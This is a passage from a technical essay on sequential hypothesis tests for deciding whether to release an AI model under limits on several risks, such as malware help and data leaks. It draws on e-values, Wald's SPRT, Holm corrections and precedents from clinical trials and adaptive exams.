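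Each item therefore looks the same under the safe model as under some unsafe model. The score is a supermartingale under the safe model too, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The test would then release a safe model at most 5% of the time, which is also the developer's limit for releasing an unsafe one.

This doesn't depend on the malware rate being 1%. A model with a leak rate of 5% is unsafe whatever its malware rate. Its malware rate may be so close to zero that a clean result on a malware item is almost certain, so a score that meets the requirement can't rise after a clean result. The malware rate may also be close to 100%, so the score can't rise after a failure either.

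This is a case of a general theorem by Ramdas and colleagues about fork-convexity. A set of distributions is fork-convex if it contains every distribution built by following one member up to some item, looking at the results, and then continuing under another member or a weighted combination of the two. They prove that a supermartingale under every member of a set is also a supermartingale under every distribution that such switching can produce, including the limits of infinitely many switches. Switching can produce the safe model, which fails 1% of both malware and leak items, by using (1%, 5%) for every malware item and (5%, 1%) for every leak item.

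Their example is a sequence of coin flips. The null hypothesis is that the flips are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. A coin with a constant but unknown bias satisfies this. Switching to another bias before each flip can produce every possible distribution of heads and tails, so a supermartingale under this null can never rise and has no power against any alternative.

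Switching is different from ordinary averaging. Suppose one coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 70%. If you pick a coin at random and keep flipping it, you will see about 30% or about 70% heads, but if you pick again before every flip, you will see about 50%. Like the coin you keep, a model that really is (1%, 5%) has the same high leak rate throughout the run, so the evidence for it accumulates. The supermartingale condition doesn't account for this because it covers only the next item.

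*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) proves that, under weak conditions, bounded scores with power exist exactly when ordinary tests with power exist. A score has power if its expected value is at most 1 under the null but above 1 under the alternative. For two dimensions, running the fixed 153-item test in each is an ordinary test with power, because an unsafe model passes both at most 4.9% of the time and a model with rates of 1% passes both about 87% of the time. A score of 20 for passing both and 0 otherwise then has an expected value below 1 for every unsafe model and above 17 for the model with 1% rates. A useful score can therefore be computed after all 306 items, but not under a rule that forbids expected growth under the null at every item.

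The rule is less strict if the developer updates the score only after each pair of one malware item and one leak item. Every unsafe model fails at least one item in a pair at least 5% of the time, while a model that fails 1% of each type of item does so only about 2% of the time. A test of this single failure rate can therefore distinguish that model from the unsafe ones, but the developer can stop only at the end of a pair.

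The difficulty also depends on which hypothesis is the null. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests the null that an AI system performs well enough in every sufficiently large subgroup of inputs. Under this null, each item has at least the required chance of success, whichever subgroup the auditor draws it from. One running likelihood ratio is then a supermartingale, even if the auditor chooses subgroups based on earlier results. A single score of this kind can show that a weakness exists somewhere, but showing that none exists in any of several dimensions requires a different kind of score.

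### Items scored in several dimensions

Graders often score the same response for malware and for leaks, so an item has four possible results. Suppose the malware rate is a, the leak rate is b, and the model fails in both ways on a share q of the items. The probabilities are:

| | No leak | Leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help with malware** | 1 − a − b + q | b − q | 1 − a |
| **Help with malware** | a − q | q | a |
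| **Total** | 1 − b | b | 1 |

The two failure rates determine the totals but not the four individual cells. At rates of 1% and 1%, q can be anything from 0% to 1%, so "(1%, 1%)" no longer describes an exact model. A likelihood for the whole result needs a value of q for each model being compared. The number of unknown probabilities grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With three dimensions, there are eight possible results, and four probabilities remain unknown after the three rates are fixed. With ten dimensions, 1,013 remain unknown.

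The choice of q matters. The next table compares (1%, 1%) with (5%, 1%), first when failures are independent and then when half of each model's leaks occur together with a malware failure.

| Result of the item | Update if failures are independent | Update if half the leaks coincide with malware failures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither failure | +0.041 | +0.041 |
| Malware only | −1.609 | −2.197 |
| Leak only | +0.041 | 0 |
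| Both failures | −1.609 | 0 |

A response that fails in both ways is strong evidence against release if failures are independent, but it is no evidence under the other assumption, because both models then produce it 0.5% of the time. A developer who wants to use the full likelihood therefore needs evidence about which failures coincide. Such evidence is scarce for a good model, because when each failure rate is 1% and failures are independent, only one response in 10,000 fails in both ways.

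A developer can instead make no assumption about how failures coincide and look for a score that is a supermartingale under every unsafe model. *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses* (2023) examines in general when a composite null can be tested with power against a composite alternative. Here, if every risk has the same 5% limit, a supermartingale can have power against a safe model only if that model's any-failure rate is below 5%.

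Model B from the comparison of pass conditions illustrates the reason. It fails 2% of items in each of three dimensions and never in two at once, so its any-failure rate is 6%. Now imagine three other models that each fail 6% of items, all of them in a single dimension. Each violates one limit, but their average produces the same results as model B with the same probabilities. A score that has no expected growth under any of the three has none under their average, and therefore none under model B. (Tiny rates in place of the zeros lead to the same conclusion, and they ensure that every sequence of earlier results is possible under each imagined model.)

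The same construction works if a result can fail in several dimensions at once. We assign each failing result to one of the dimensions in which it failed, and build one imagined model from each group. Each imagined model has the same overall failure rate as the original model, but all its failures include the group's dimension. If that rate is at least 5%, every imagined model is unsafe. The average of the imagined models, weighted by group size, is the original model.

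The one-rate test applied to "any failure" has power if the any-failure rate is below 5%, since every unsafe model has an any-failure rate of at least 5%. But the test slows down sharply as dimensions are added. The table shows the greatest possible average growth of the log score for a model that fails 1% of items in each dimension and never fails the same item in more than one dimension. The last column divides 3.00, the logarithm of 20, by this growth.

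| Dimensions | Any-failure rate | Growth per item | Approximate items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0247 | 121 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.0121 | 247 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.0049 | 613 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.0011 | 2,660 |
| 5 | 5% | 0 | no power |

No supermartingale can grow faster, because some average of unsafe models has the same mix of failures as the tested model and differs only in its overall failure rate, which is 5% of items. With five dimensions, a supermartingale cannot identify a model that is at the acceptable level in all five.

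### The smallest of the separate scores

To avoid this problem, the developer can keep a separate likelihood ratio for each dimension and use the smallest as the score for the release decision. Let L₁ be the likelihood ratio for malware and L₂ the likelihood ratio for leaks, each computed as in the one-rate test. The developer releases the model once min(L₁, L₂) reaches 20.

An unsafe model violates the limit in at least one dimension, which we can call j. In that dimension the failure rate is at least 5%, so L_j is a supermartingale by the argument for the one-rate test. The smallest score can never exceed L_j. Whenever the developer stops, at a time τ that may depend on the results,

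$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k L_k(\tau)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_j(\tau)\big] \;\le\; 1.$$

The minimum is therefore an e-process. The developer does not need to know which dimension is j, because the minimum never exceeds any of the scores. The minimum can reach 20 only if L_j does, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

Yet the minimum is not a supermartingale. Suppose the model is (1%, 5%), the malware score is 4 and the leak score is 8. A malware item multiplies the malware score by 1.034 on average, so the minimum has an expected value of about 4.13 after the next malware item, even though the model is unsafe. More malware items can raise the minimum only as far as the leak score, 8. The leak score of an unsafe model like this one has at most a one-in-eight chance of ever reaching 8, so the protection against false release remains even though the minimum may grow for a while.

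Each dimension's score still has fixed updates, but their effect on the minimum depends on all the scores. In the same position, a clean leak item leaves the minimum at 4. A leak failure lowers the leak score from 8 to 1.6, which becomes the new minimum. The logarithm of the minimum therefore falls by 0.92, while that of the leak score falls by 1.61.

If each item tests one dimension, the minimum is also the likelihood ratio between (1%, 1%) and whichever of (5%, 1%) and (1%, 5%) fits better. This is the refitting method with the safe side fixed and only two unsafe models to choose from. Two are enough because each score covers a whole strip of the unsafe region, but in general each distribution in the null may need its own score. Ramdas and colleagues prove that an e-process can lie at or below some supermartingale only if it remains valid under all the switching described above. The minimum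 does not remain valid, since it grows under the safe model, so replacing it with any supermartingale would lose that power.

Their test for exchangeability has the same structure and shows that such scores can work where supermartingales fail. It compares the best-fitting coin of constant bias with a mixture of models in which each result depends on the previous one. They applied it to North London rainfall records covering 4,404 days, 59% of them rainy, and it clearly rejected the hypothesis that the order of wet and dry days doesn't matter.

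Other sequential problems also lead to the minimum. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, compare forecasts made several days ahead by splitting them into interleaved series, each with its own score. If the null applies to every series, they average the scores. If it only implies that at least one series satisfies its condition, they take the minimum. Averaging would be dangerous in a release test because a model with rates of 5% and 1% has a leak score that grows without limit and would eventually push the average past any threshold. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (2018) studies a choice among several data sources when only one can be sampled at a time. To reject the hypothesis that at least one source has a mean below a threshold, the likelihood-ratio test uses the smallest of the sources' separate statistics. This closely matches a release test in which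 each item covers one dimension, if clean responses count as 1, failures count as 0 and the threshold is 95%.

Items scored in several dimensions don't require a joint likelihood if the test uses the minimum. The proof uses only the failure rate in the violated dimension, so failures in different dimensions may coincide in any pattern. As in the one-rate test, that rate, given the earlier results, must be at least 5% for every item counted.

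The minimum can still be less efficient than other e-processes. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) describes the construction for general composite nulls and notes that related scores have less power in some settings than scores designed for the fastest growth. In long runs, however, the minimum has a large advantage over the supermartingales in the table. If a model fails 1% of items in every dimension and the grader scores each item in all of them, the logarithm of each score grows by an average of 0.0247 per item. The logarithm of the minimum grows at the same rate in the long run, whether there are two dimensions or five. Random variation keeps the minimum somewhat below a typical single score, and this gap widens with the number of dimensions.

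## Running a separate sequential test for each risk

A developer only needs to run the one-rate SPRT separately for each risk, release the model once it has passed every test, and block it as soon as it fails one. The smallest of the scores across risks is useful in a proof, but the developer does not have to compute it.

Suppose the three dimensions are again malware, leaks and medical advice, each with its own set of items, a limit of 5% and an acceptable level of 1%. Each dimension has its own running total, updated as in the one-rate test. The model passes a dimension's test when that total reaches the upper boundary and fails when it reaches the lower one.

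As with the fixed tests, the developer does not divide α among the tests, because an unsafe model has to pass the test for the limit it violates to be released. The bound on the probability of a false block needs a correction, because any one of the three tests can block a good model.

### Dividing β among the tests

With the boundaries from the one-rate example, 2.89 and −2.25, each test may block a good model 10% of the time. If the dimensions are independent, a model with a 1% failure rate in each of them passes all three tests with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. The actual probability is somewhat higher because the total overshoots the boundaries. By exact calculation, each test blocks such a model 6.0% of the time, so the model passes all three 83% of the time, which is still below the developer's minimum of 90%.

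The remedy is to divide β by three, much as Spotify does with its guardrail metrics. Each test then blocks a good model at most 3.33% of the time, so the probability that at least one test blocks it is at most the sum, 10%. This bound holds however the failures in different dimensions are related. A developer who was sure the failures were independent could allow each test 3.45% instead, but such a small gain hardly justifies the extra assumption.

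The new boundaries are

$$\ln\frac{1-0.0333}{0.05} = 2.96, \qquad \ln\frac{0.0333}{0.95} = -3.35.$$

In each dimension, the test now works as follows:

| Failures so far | Clean items needed to pass | Fail if clean items number at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 111 | – |
| 2 | 150 | – |
| 3 | 189 | 35 |
| 4 | 228 | 74 |

Passing takes almost the same evidence as before, 72 clean items in a row instead of 71. Blocking the model now takes three early failures, whereas two could be enough under the old boundaries. The new boundaries are still Wald's approximate ones. The conservative boundaries, 3.00 and −3.40, guarantee both error bounds exactly and change each entry in the table by only one item.

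By Wald's approximation, a good model's total ends at an average of 0.967 × 2.96 − 0.033 × 3.35, or 2.75. Dividing by the expected update of 0.0247 gives about 111 items per dimension and 334 in total. The exact average is slightly higher, at about 115 items per dimension, or 344 in total. The smallest fixed test with the same error bounds uses 208 items and allows five failures, so three of them use 624. A 181-item test that allows four failures would block 3.6% of good models, which is slightly too many. The sequential tests therefore save about 45% of the items, and each blocks a good model as often as the 208-item fixed test does, 1.9% of the time.

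Dividing β lengthens testing mostly for bad models. At a failure rate of 5%, the test takes about 88 items on average by exact count, compared with 62 when β was 10%. The fixed test would take about 118 if the developer stopped it at the sixth failure. For good models, the number of items needed per dimension grows slowly as dimensions are added. With ten dimensions, each test gets a β of 1%, and a good model needs about 118 items per dimension by Wald's approximation, seven more than with three dimensions.

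The developer can also divide β unequally. If malware items require an expert grader, the developer could give malware 6% and the other two dimensions 2% each. By Wald's approximation, the malware test then takes about 105 items for a good model, and the others take about 115. The gain is small, and the developer has to fix the shares before testing.

### Why the tests may stop at different times

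Suppose the model fails no malware items, one leak item and two medical items, with all three failures early in the run. It passes the malware test at item 72, the leak test at item 112 and the medical test at item 152. The developer can stop drawing malware items after the first 72 and release the model after 336 items in total.

An earlier pass still counts, whatever the other totals were at the time, because the 5% bound covers the chance that an unsafe dimension's total *ever* reaches the upper boundary. In this respect, the separate tests are slightly less demanding than the smallest-score rule, which requires all the scores to be above the threshold at the same time.

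Clinical trials also stop collecting some kinds of data before others. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Type I and II Familywise Error* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) gives the example of the Women's Health Initiative, a large prevention study in the United States. The study dropped its cardiovascular outcomes for hormone therapy in 2002 and its cancer outcomes in 2005, but continued to follow participants for dementia.

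Dropping a risk once its test ends saves fewer responses if each response is scored for all three risks, because the developer has to keep generating responses until the slowest test ends. For a good model with independent failures, that takes about 165 responses on average, compared with 208 for the fixed tests. It still saves as much grading, since graders can stop checking for malware once that test ends.

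If grading continues after the model passes the malware test, the model may fail three of the next few items. The developer can let the pass stand and the false-release bound still holds, since it already allows for a lucky start. Withdrawing the pass would make false release rarer and false block more common. Either policy is defensible, but the developer has to choose one beforehand, and three malware failures in quick succession will be hard to ignore even if the plan is to let the pass stand.

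### Which risk to test first

The order of the tests does not change the average total for a model that passes them all. For a bad model, however, it determines how soon the developer finds out. Consider a model with a failure rate of 5% on malware and 1% in the other two dimensions:

| Order of testing | Average number of items before a decision |
|---|---|
| Malware first | 99 |
| Malware second | 207 |
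| Malware last | 312 |
| One item from each dimension in turn | about 220 |

Interleaving avoids the worst case, but it uses no fewer items than choosing an order at random, which averages 206, because the two good dimensions also use items while the evidence on malware builds up. Interleaving makes more sense when saving time matters more than saving items and the three tests can run in parallel.

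A developer who has some idea of where the model is weak can order the tests to lower their expected total cost. If the tests are independent, the cheapest order starts with the test that has the highest ratio of blocking probability to expected cost. Suppose the malware test costs $1,000 and has a 30% chance of blocking the model, while the leak test costs $200 and has a 10% chance. The second test runs only if the first doesn't block the model. Starting with the leak test costs 200 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $1,100 on average, and starting with the malware test costs 1,000 + 0.7 × 200 = $1,140, so the leak test should come first even though it is less likely to block the model.

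The developer may also change the order during the run, for example by moving to whichever dimension has the lowest total. The bound on false release still holds if the results affect only which dimension comes next, not which items the developer draws within it.

### Running out of items

An SPRT has no fixed maximum length and tends to run longest for models in the indifference zone. A developer with a limited budget therefore needs a rule for tests that are still undecided when the items run out.

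If a test is still undecided at the maximum sample size, the safe rule is not to release the model. In *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Familywise Error*, Bartroff and Song (2013) accept every null hypothesis that is unresolved at that point. When the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, accepting it means not releasing the model. Stopping at the maximum can then only prevent releases, so the bound on false release still holds. Releasing a model because its total was positive at the end would break that bound.

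The bound on false block is harder to keep. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, warn that a maximum sample size may make it impossible to satisfy both error bounds. For such cases they offer a version that stops early only to reject null hypotheses, which here means only to pass a dimension.

In the three-dimension example, suppose the developer caps each test at 208 items, the size of the fixed test. A good model can then pass with at most three failures, because passing with four takes 232 items. It passes a given test 90.5% of the time, and all three only 74% of the time if the tests are independent. With a cap of 312 items, the model can pass with up to six failures, and it fails to pass a given test 3.1% of the time, which is within the 3.33% allowed. The developer should therefore plan for 312 items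 per dimension, even though the average is about 115. The fixed test has a lower maximum because it always uses 208 items.

Recording undecided tests separately from failed ones is also useful. Both prevent release, but after an undecided test, testing more items might still clear the model.

### When each verdict has to be reliable

Wrongly passing one dimension does no harm if another test blocks the model, unless the developer acts on each verdict separately. For example, a company might claim publicly that its model meets the leak limit, or remove a privacy filter while keeping the malware filter. If the model is at the limit in all three dimensions and the tests are independent, the chance that it wrongly passes at least one test is about 14%, even though the chance that it passes all three and is released is only about one in 8,000.

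The relevant measure is then the familywise error rate. Its type I version is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis, which here means passing at least one unsafe dimension. Its type II version is the probability of failing at least one good dimension. The simplest way to control both is to divide α and β by three. The boundaries become 4.06 and −3.38, a dimension with a clean record passes after 99 items, and a good model needs about 154 items per dimension by Wald's approximation.

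Bartroff and Song improve on this with a sequential version of Sture Holm's 1979 method. The test statistics in all unfinished dimensions advance together. The first dimension to pass must meet the threshold for α/3, the second for α/2, and the last for the full α. The thresholds for failing relax in the same way. In the example, the upper boundaries are 4.06, 3.66 and 2.96.

Relaxing the thresholds is safe regardless of how the dimensions are correlated. Suppose m of the k dimensions are unsafe. Before the first wrong pass, at most k − m dimensions have passed, all of them safe. Each unsafe dimension is therefore still tested against a threshold for α/m or stricter, and the m chances of error add up to at most α.

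The next table applies the three methods to the run described earlier, with no failures on malware, one on leaks and two on medical advice:

| Method | Malware | Leaks | Medical advice | Total items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full α in each test | 72 | 112 | 152 | 336 |
| Sequential Holm | 99 | 129 | 152 | 380 |
| α divided by three in each test | 99 | 139 | 179 | 417 |

Bartroff and Song compared their sequential Holm procedure with three others by simulating yes-or-no data, 100,000 times per setting. Each stream had a success rate of 40% or 60%, and the error bounds were 5% and 20%. With ten streams, five at each rate, sequential Holm used 550 observations on average. Separate SPRTs with both bounds divided by ten used 587, and Holm's fixed-sample method used 1,240. A sequential scheme by De and Baron, which keeps sampling all streams until it can decide on every one, used 1,295. Most of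 the saving comes from stopping each stream once the test reaches a decision on it, and relatively little comes from Holm's relaxed thresholds. The simulations used Wald's approximate boundaries, and the error rates never exceeded the intended limits.

Sequential Holm has no advantage for a plain release decision. The separate tests already use the full α, so the thresholds for passing cannot be relaxed further, and testing ends at the first failed dimension, before the thresholds for failing can relax. The extra items the method requires are justified only if the developer needs all three verdicts, including those that come after a failure.

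A developer who can fix the order of the hypotheses in advance can get reliable verdicts with fewer test items. Bartroff and Song prove that each hypothesis can be tested at the full α if a rejection counts only after all the earlier hypotheses have been rejected. The first wrong pass can then occur only in the first unsafe dimension on the list, and its probability is at most 5%. Each pass is therefore a reliable claim, and the procedure needs no more items than the plain release rule. However, if the order is malware, leaks, medical advice, a model that fails on malware cannot pass on leaks, however good its results there.

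They applied this method to data on chromosome damage in patients taking a tuberculosis drug. In 50,000 random reorderings of the 31 cases, deciding on all six hypotheses took an average of 18.9 cases. Checking at only five points, with a critical value adjusted for the number of checks, gave the same average. This result is encouraging for developers who grade items in batches, but it comes from only one small data set.

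Bartroff and Song also give a procedure that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejected null hypotheses that are true. Controlling this rate suits a search through thousands of genes, where a few false leads do little harm. It is too lenient for risk limits, because a 5% rate would allow, on average, one unsafe dimension among 20 that pass.

### Precedents in clinical trials

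Drug trials raise the same problem with two requirements, since a treatment has to work and be tolerable. *Group sequential tests for bivariate response* (Jennison and Turnbull, 1993) develops tests for showing that a new treatment is both as effective and as safe as the current standard. In a group sequential test, researchers check the results after each group of patients instead of after each patient. Jennison and Turnbull define their tests in terms of the two responses jointly, without combining them into one summary statistic. They show how to satisfy conditions on the type I error and how to find the sample size for a given power, which is the probability of accepting a treatment that is good enough. For normally distributed responses, they compute the tests' properties by numerical integration.

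Bryant and Day's 1995 design for two-stage early cancer trials is closer to the release example, because it has no comparison group and counts yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers stop after the first stage if too few patients have responded or too many have had toxic side effects. Otherwise they recruit a second group, and the treatment must also meet both requirements at the end. In R Documentation's example for *freq_binom_two_bryantday_twostage*, a response rate of 10% is too low and 30% is desirable, while a toxicity rate of 30% is too high and 10% is acceptable.

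The error bounds have the same structure as in the three-dimension example. The 10% bound on accepting a treatment that is too toxic applies whether its response rate is poor or good, so the researchers don't divide it between the two outcomes. The 80% power applies to the whole trial, which leaves 20% to cover both ways of rejecting a good treatment.

Two later designs check toxicity and response on different schedules. *An evaluation of a Simon 2-Stage phase II clinical trial design* (2011) combines a two-stage test of response with toxicity monitoring after every patient. In an example from *Flexible Bivariate Phase II Clinical Trial Design Incorporating Toxicity and Response* (2013), a committee checks toxicity at four evenly spaced times and response only at the second and fourth. Both papers use simulation to find the error rates of the combined design. An AI developer could similarly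 score the malware test automatically after every item and send medical answers to doctors in batches.

*On construction of single-arm two-stage designs* (2019) criticises existing joint tests of response and toxicity for setting their cut-offs at particular points on the boundary of the null hypothesis without showing that the error is largest there. Running a separate test for each limit avoids this weakness because the error bound covers every unsafe model.

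Not all trial designs enforce both requirements. In *Treatment Comparisons Based on Two-Dimensional Safety and Efficacy Alternatives in Oncology Trials*, Thall and Cheng (1999) let physicians specify how much extra toxicity a given gain in efficacy would justify, but they found that oncologists often set absolute lower limits on efficacy, safety or both.

### What a pass means in AgentAssay

The direction of the null hypothesis can be easy to miss in software for testing AI systems. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report by an independent researcher, describes a framework for checking whether an AI agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or underlying model. The framework runs the agent repeatedly on each test scenario and returns a verdict of PASS, FAIL or INCONCLUSIVE. A suite passes only if every scenario does, which is the all-limits rule.

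In the version with a fixed number of trials, the framework returns PASS only if the whole confidence interval for the agent's success rate is at or above the required threshold. If the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its trials, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE after 100 trials and PASS after 200.

The sequential version reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the success rate is at or above the threshold, and its alternative is that the rate is at least a margin δ below it. A PASS means the test accepted the null, so the probability of wrongly passing an agent is bounded by β instead of α. This bound holds only if the agent's success rate is at least δ below the threshold.

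In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 90%, δ is 10 percentage points, α is 5% and β is 10%. An agent with a success rate of 80% may pass the test up to about 10% of the time. An agent with a rate of 85% is in the indifference zone and, by Wald's approximation, passes about half the time, even though it is below the threshold. A PASS verdict therefore doesn't establish that an agent's success rate is at least 90%.

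The developer can keep the formulas. If 90% is the minimum success rate for release, it should be the *lower* of the two rates in the test, and the upper rate could be 97%, for example. The developer then sets β to the acceptable probability of false release. Reproducing one test from the three-dimension example would require success rates of 95% and 99%, a β of 5% and an α of 3.33%.

For suites with several scenarios, Bhardwaj adds Holm's correction. Rejecting a null hypothesis here means finding that the agent has become worse, so the correction protects against false FAILs. Those are the right errors to correct for under an all-limits rule, for the same reason that the developer divides β in the three-dimension example. But the correction also makes a FAIL harder to reach, and it doesn't limit false PASSes, so the individual tests have to limit those.

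Some of the numbers are also wrong. Bhardwaj states that the sequential test in the example takes about 52 trials on average for an agent at 90% and 34 for one at 80%, but Wald's formulas, which he uses, give about 54 in both cases. His formula for the fixed test gives 190 trials, not the 109 he states. He presents the formula as applying to a test of a single version against a threshold, but it includes a factor of two that belongs in a comparison of two versions. A fixed test of one version would need only about 100 trials by the usual normal approximation. The sequential test therefore saves a little under half of the trials in this example, whether or not the agent has become worse. Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78% in his experiments.

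The framework's deployment gate also caps the number of trials per scenario and sends INCONCLUSIVE results to a person for review instead of blocking the release automatically. Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 trials for typical automated pipelines and says this is enough to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more. But the gate's final verdict compares the new version with the old one, and by his formula, detecting a drop from 90% to 75% with 90% power takes 106 trials of each version. With 30 of each, the power is only about 47%. He defines PASS in this comparison as requiring sufficient power, so a gate that followed the definition strictly would send every such agent to manual review unless it had already failed.

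## Building one joint test

A developer can also combine the results from all dimensions into a single score and stop testing when that score is high enough. This joint test is harder to design and explain than separate tests. It can be worth the effort if the pass rule lets a good result in one dimension offset a bad one in another, if one item gives information about several dimensions, or if the failure rates are so closely related that one helps predict another.

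### A limit on the average

A limit on the average failure rate is the clearest case for a joint test, because no set of limits on single rates describes the same rule. Suppose a grader scores every response for malware, leaks and medical advice, and the developer wants the average of the three rates to be below 5%. Let Y be the share of the three dimensions in which a response fails, so Y is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The long-run mean of Y is the average failure rate. The developer starts a score at 1 and multiplies it after each response by

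$$1 + (0.05 - Y).$$

If the average failure rate is 5% or more, this factor has an expected value of at most 1. The score is therefore a test supermartingale for the whole unsafe region, and the developer can release the model when the score reaches 20. A clean response adds 0.049 to the natural logarithm of the score, and a response that fails in one, two or three dimensions subtracts 0.33, 0.96 or 3.00. If no response fails, the score reaches 20 after 62 responses. A failure in one dimension cancels about seven clean responses.

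The developer does not need to know how failures coincide, although this affects the length of the test. A model with a 1% failure rate in each dimension needs about 80 responses if its failures never coincide and about 163 if they always do. Replacing 0.05 with 0.03 in the score gives the missing test for the earlier combined rule, which required every rate to be below 6% and the average to be below 3%.

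### Exams that measure several skills

Designers of computerised licensing exams have worked on joint tests since the 1990s. Their exams stop as soon as the answers justify a pass or a fail. The designers use item response theory, which gives the probability of a correct answer from the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. If the exam measures one ability, the pass mark is a single point on a scale, and the SPRT compares a point just below it with a point just above it.

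Spray, Abdel-fattah and colleagues (1997), in *Unidimensional Approximations for a Computerized Classification Test*, tried to extend this method to two abilities. Their passing standard was an expected share of correct answers on a reference set of items. Many combinations of the two abilities give exactly that share, so the pass mark becomes a curve, and the SPRT would need to compare two other curves, one on each side of it. But two candidates on the same curve can have different chances of answering a given item correctly, so there is no single pair of probabilities for the likelihood ratio. Failure rates have the same problem. If the malware and leak rates average 5%, the malware rate can be anything from 0% to 10%. The score for the average avoids this problem because it uses only the mean of Y, not a likelihood.

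Spray and colleagues found no straightforward, exact extension of the SPRT, so they treated the exam as if it measured one ability and ran the ordinary version. They tested this shortcut on a pool of 360 items from a mathematics exam, with 100,000 simulated candidates per setting and target error rates of 5%. They varied the strength of the second ability, its correlation with the first and the passing standard. Without limits on test length, an average of 5.6% of decisions were wrong when the second ability mattered most, and 4.2% otherwise. With 60 to 120 items per candidate and a rule against overusing the best items, the average error rate was 3.9%, about the same as for exams that measure only one ability.

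These results are good for an exam, where strength in one skill may make up for weakness in another. But they are averages over a population of candidates, many of whom are far from the pass mark. A developer is judging one model and has promised a bound that holds for it even if its profile is unusual.

Choosing two exact points, one on each side of the curve, is another way to recover a fixed update. Later exam designs place both points on a straight line through the space of abilities. The SPRT's error bounds then hold at those two points, but error rates may be quite different for candidates elsewhere along the curve.

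### When one skill predicts another

Some exams need a separate decision on each skill, which is closer to a release rule that limits every failure rate. Seitz and Frey (2013), in *The sequential probability ratio test for multidimensional adaptive testing with between-item multidimensionality*, combined the SPRT with a model of several correlated abilities. For each ability, their method compares two points that differ only in that ability, with the others held at their current estimates. If each item measures only one ability, the terms for the other abilities cancel, leaving a separate SPRT for each ability.

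The evidence on whether a joint test saves items is mixed. Seitz and Frey report shorter tests than with several one-ability exams, and they conclude that accuracy improves when there are more than two abilities. Hu, Shih and Chen (2025), in *A pre-rule for the sequential probability ratio test*, say that in the same simulations the joint exam needed as many items as separate exams for the same accuracy. Any saving must come from choosing items better, because the stopping rule is the same.

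Hu and colleagues also describe a later method, SPRT-C, which does use the correlation when deciding to stop. It replaces the current estimates of the other abilities with their expected values at each of the two points. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.8, and the points for the first ability are 2.2 and 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The expected values of the second ability are then 1.76 and 1.44. A correct answer on the second ability is more probable at the higher value, so it also counts as evidence for the higher point on the first.

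In simulations that Hu and colleagues cite, this shortened tests by up to 32% without loss of accuracy if the abilities were at least moderately correlated. But with a correlation of 0.8 and both pass marks at the population mean, SPRT-C classified 82% of candidates correctly, compared with 87% for Seitz and Frey's method.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both pass marks are at the mean and the test compares points 0.2 above and below it. An answer to an item of average difficulty on one ability then changes the log-likelihood ratio by 0.20 for that ability and by 0.16 for the other. Evidence about geometry therefore counts 80% as much towards the algebra verdict as evidence about algebra does. Yet about 20% of candidates are above the mean in one ability and below it in the other, and for them evidence about one ability favours the wrong verdict on the other. Hu and colleagues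 propose a preliminary rule for choosing between the two methods during the exam. In their simulations, it recovered much of the lost accuracy and kept the tests short.

The limits are meant to catch a model that is good in most dimensions and bad in one. Suppose earlier models with a malware rate of 5% usually had a leak rate of about 4%, while those with a malware rate of 1% had a leak rate of 1%. A malware test that used this pattern would compare malware and leak rates of (1%, 1%) with (5%, 4%), and each clean leak item would add 0.031 to the malware total.

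Now suppose the tested model is (5%, 1%) and the developer draws three leak items for every malware item. The malware item lowers the total by 0.041 on average, but the three leak items together raise it by 0.050. The total drifts upwards, and the model tends to pass the malware test because it rarely leaks personal data. Correlations between failure rates help the developer decide which dimension to test first, but they should not count as evidence that a limit holds.

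### Mixtures that average the errors

Exam designers choose particular points to represent a region. Wald also proposed mixtures over whole regions, which Tartakovsky (2024) describes as the mixture SPRT. This test bounds the weighted average of the error probabilities, and Tartakovsky notes that bounding the largest error probability too is preferable in practice.

A 5% bound on the average false release probability can leave one of the two models at almost 10%, as with the earlier equal mixture of (5%, 1%) and (1%, 5%). To keep both at or below 5%, the developer has to hold the average to 2.5% by raising the release threshold from 20 to 40. With k unsafe models of equal weight, the threshold is 20k.

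After this correction, the mixture has no advantage over the smallest of the separate scores. If each item tests one dimension and L₁ and L₂ are the likelihood ratios for malware and leaks, the ratio between the safe model and the mixture is

$$\frac{2}{1/L_1 + 1/L_2},$$

the harmonic mean of the two. A harmonic mean of two numbers is never more than twice the smaller one, so it can reach 40 only if both L₁ and L₂ are at least 20. The corrected mixture therefore never releases a model sooner than the minimum does, and usually takes longer.

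Averaging is more useful on the safe side. Polson and colleagues prove that a weighted average of valid running scores is also valid. In one dimension, a developer could average two likelihood ratios against a 5% rate, one for a safe rate of 1% and one for 2.5%. If the model's true rate is 2.5%, the logarithm of the 1% score has almost no drift, but the logarithm of the 2.5% score grows by an average of 0.008 per item. The average of the two scores reaches 20 no later than when either score reaches 40. A developer willing to release a model with a true rate of 2.5% can therefore expect to do so after about 460 items, instead of relying on chance fluctuations in the 1% score. For a model with a 1% rate, averaging raises the average test length from 121 items to up to about 149.

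Another construction chooses the weights on the unsafe side by optimisation. Polson and colleagues describe the numeraire, a score that has an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution in the null and grows fastest, on a logarithmic scale, under one chosen alternative. It exists for any composite null. If the developer applies it one response at a time, it grows no faster than the best supermartingale, whose growth rate falls to zero with five dimensions in the running example. A numeraire for a whole batch of responses can have power where the single-response version has none, but the developer has to wait until the end of the batch.

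### Generalised likelihood ratios and universal inference

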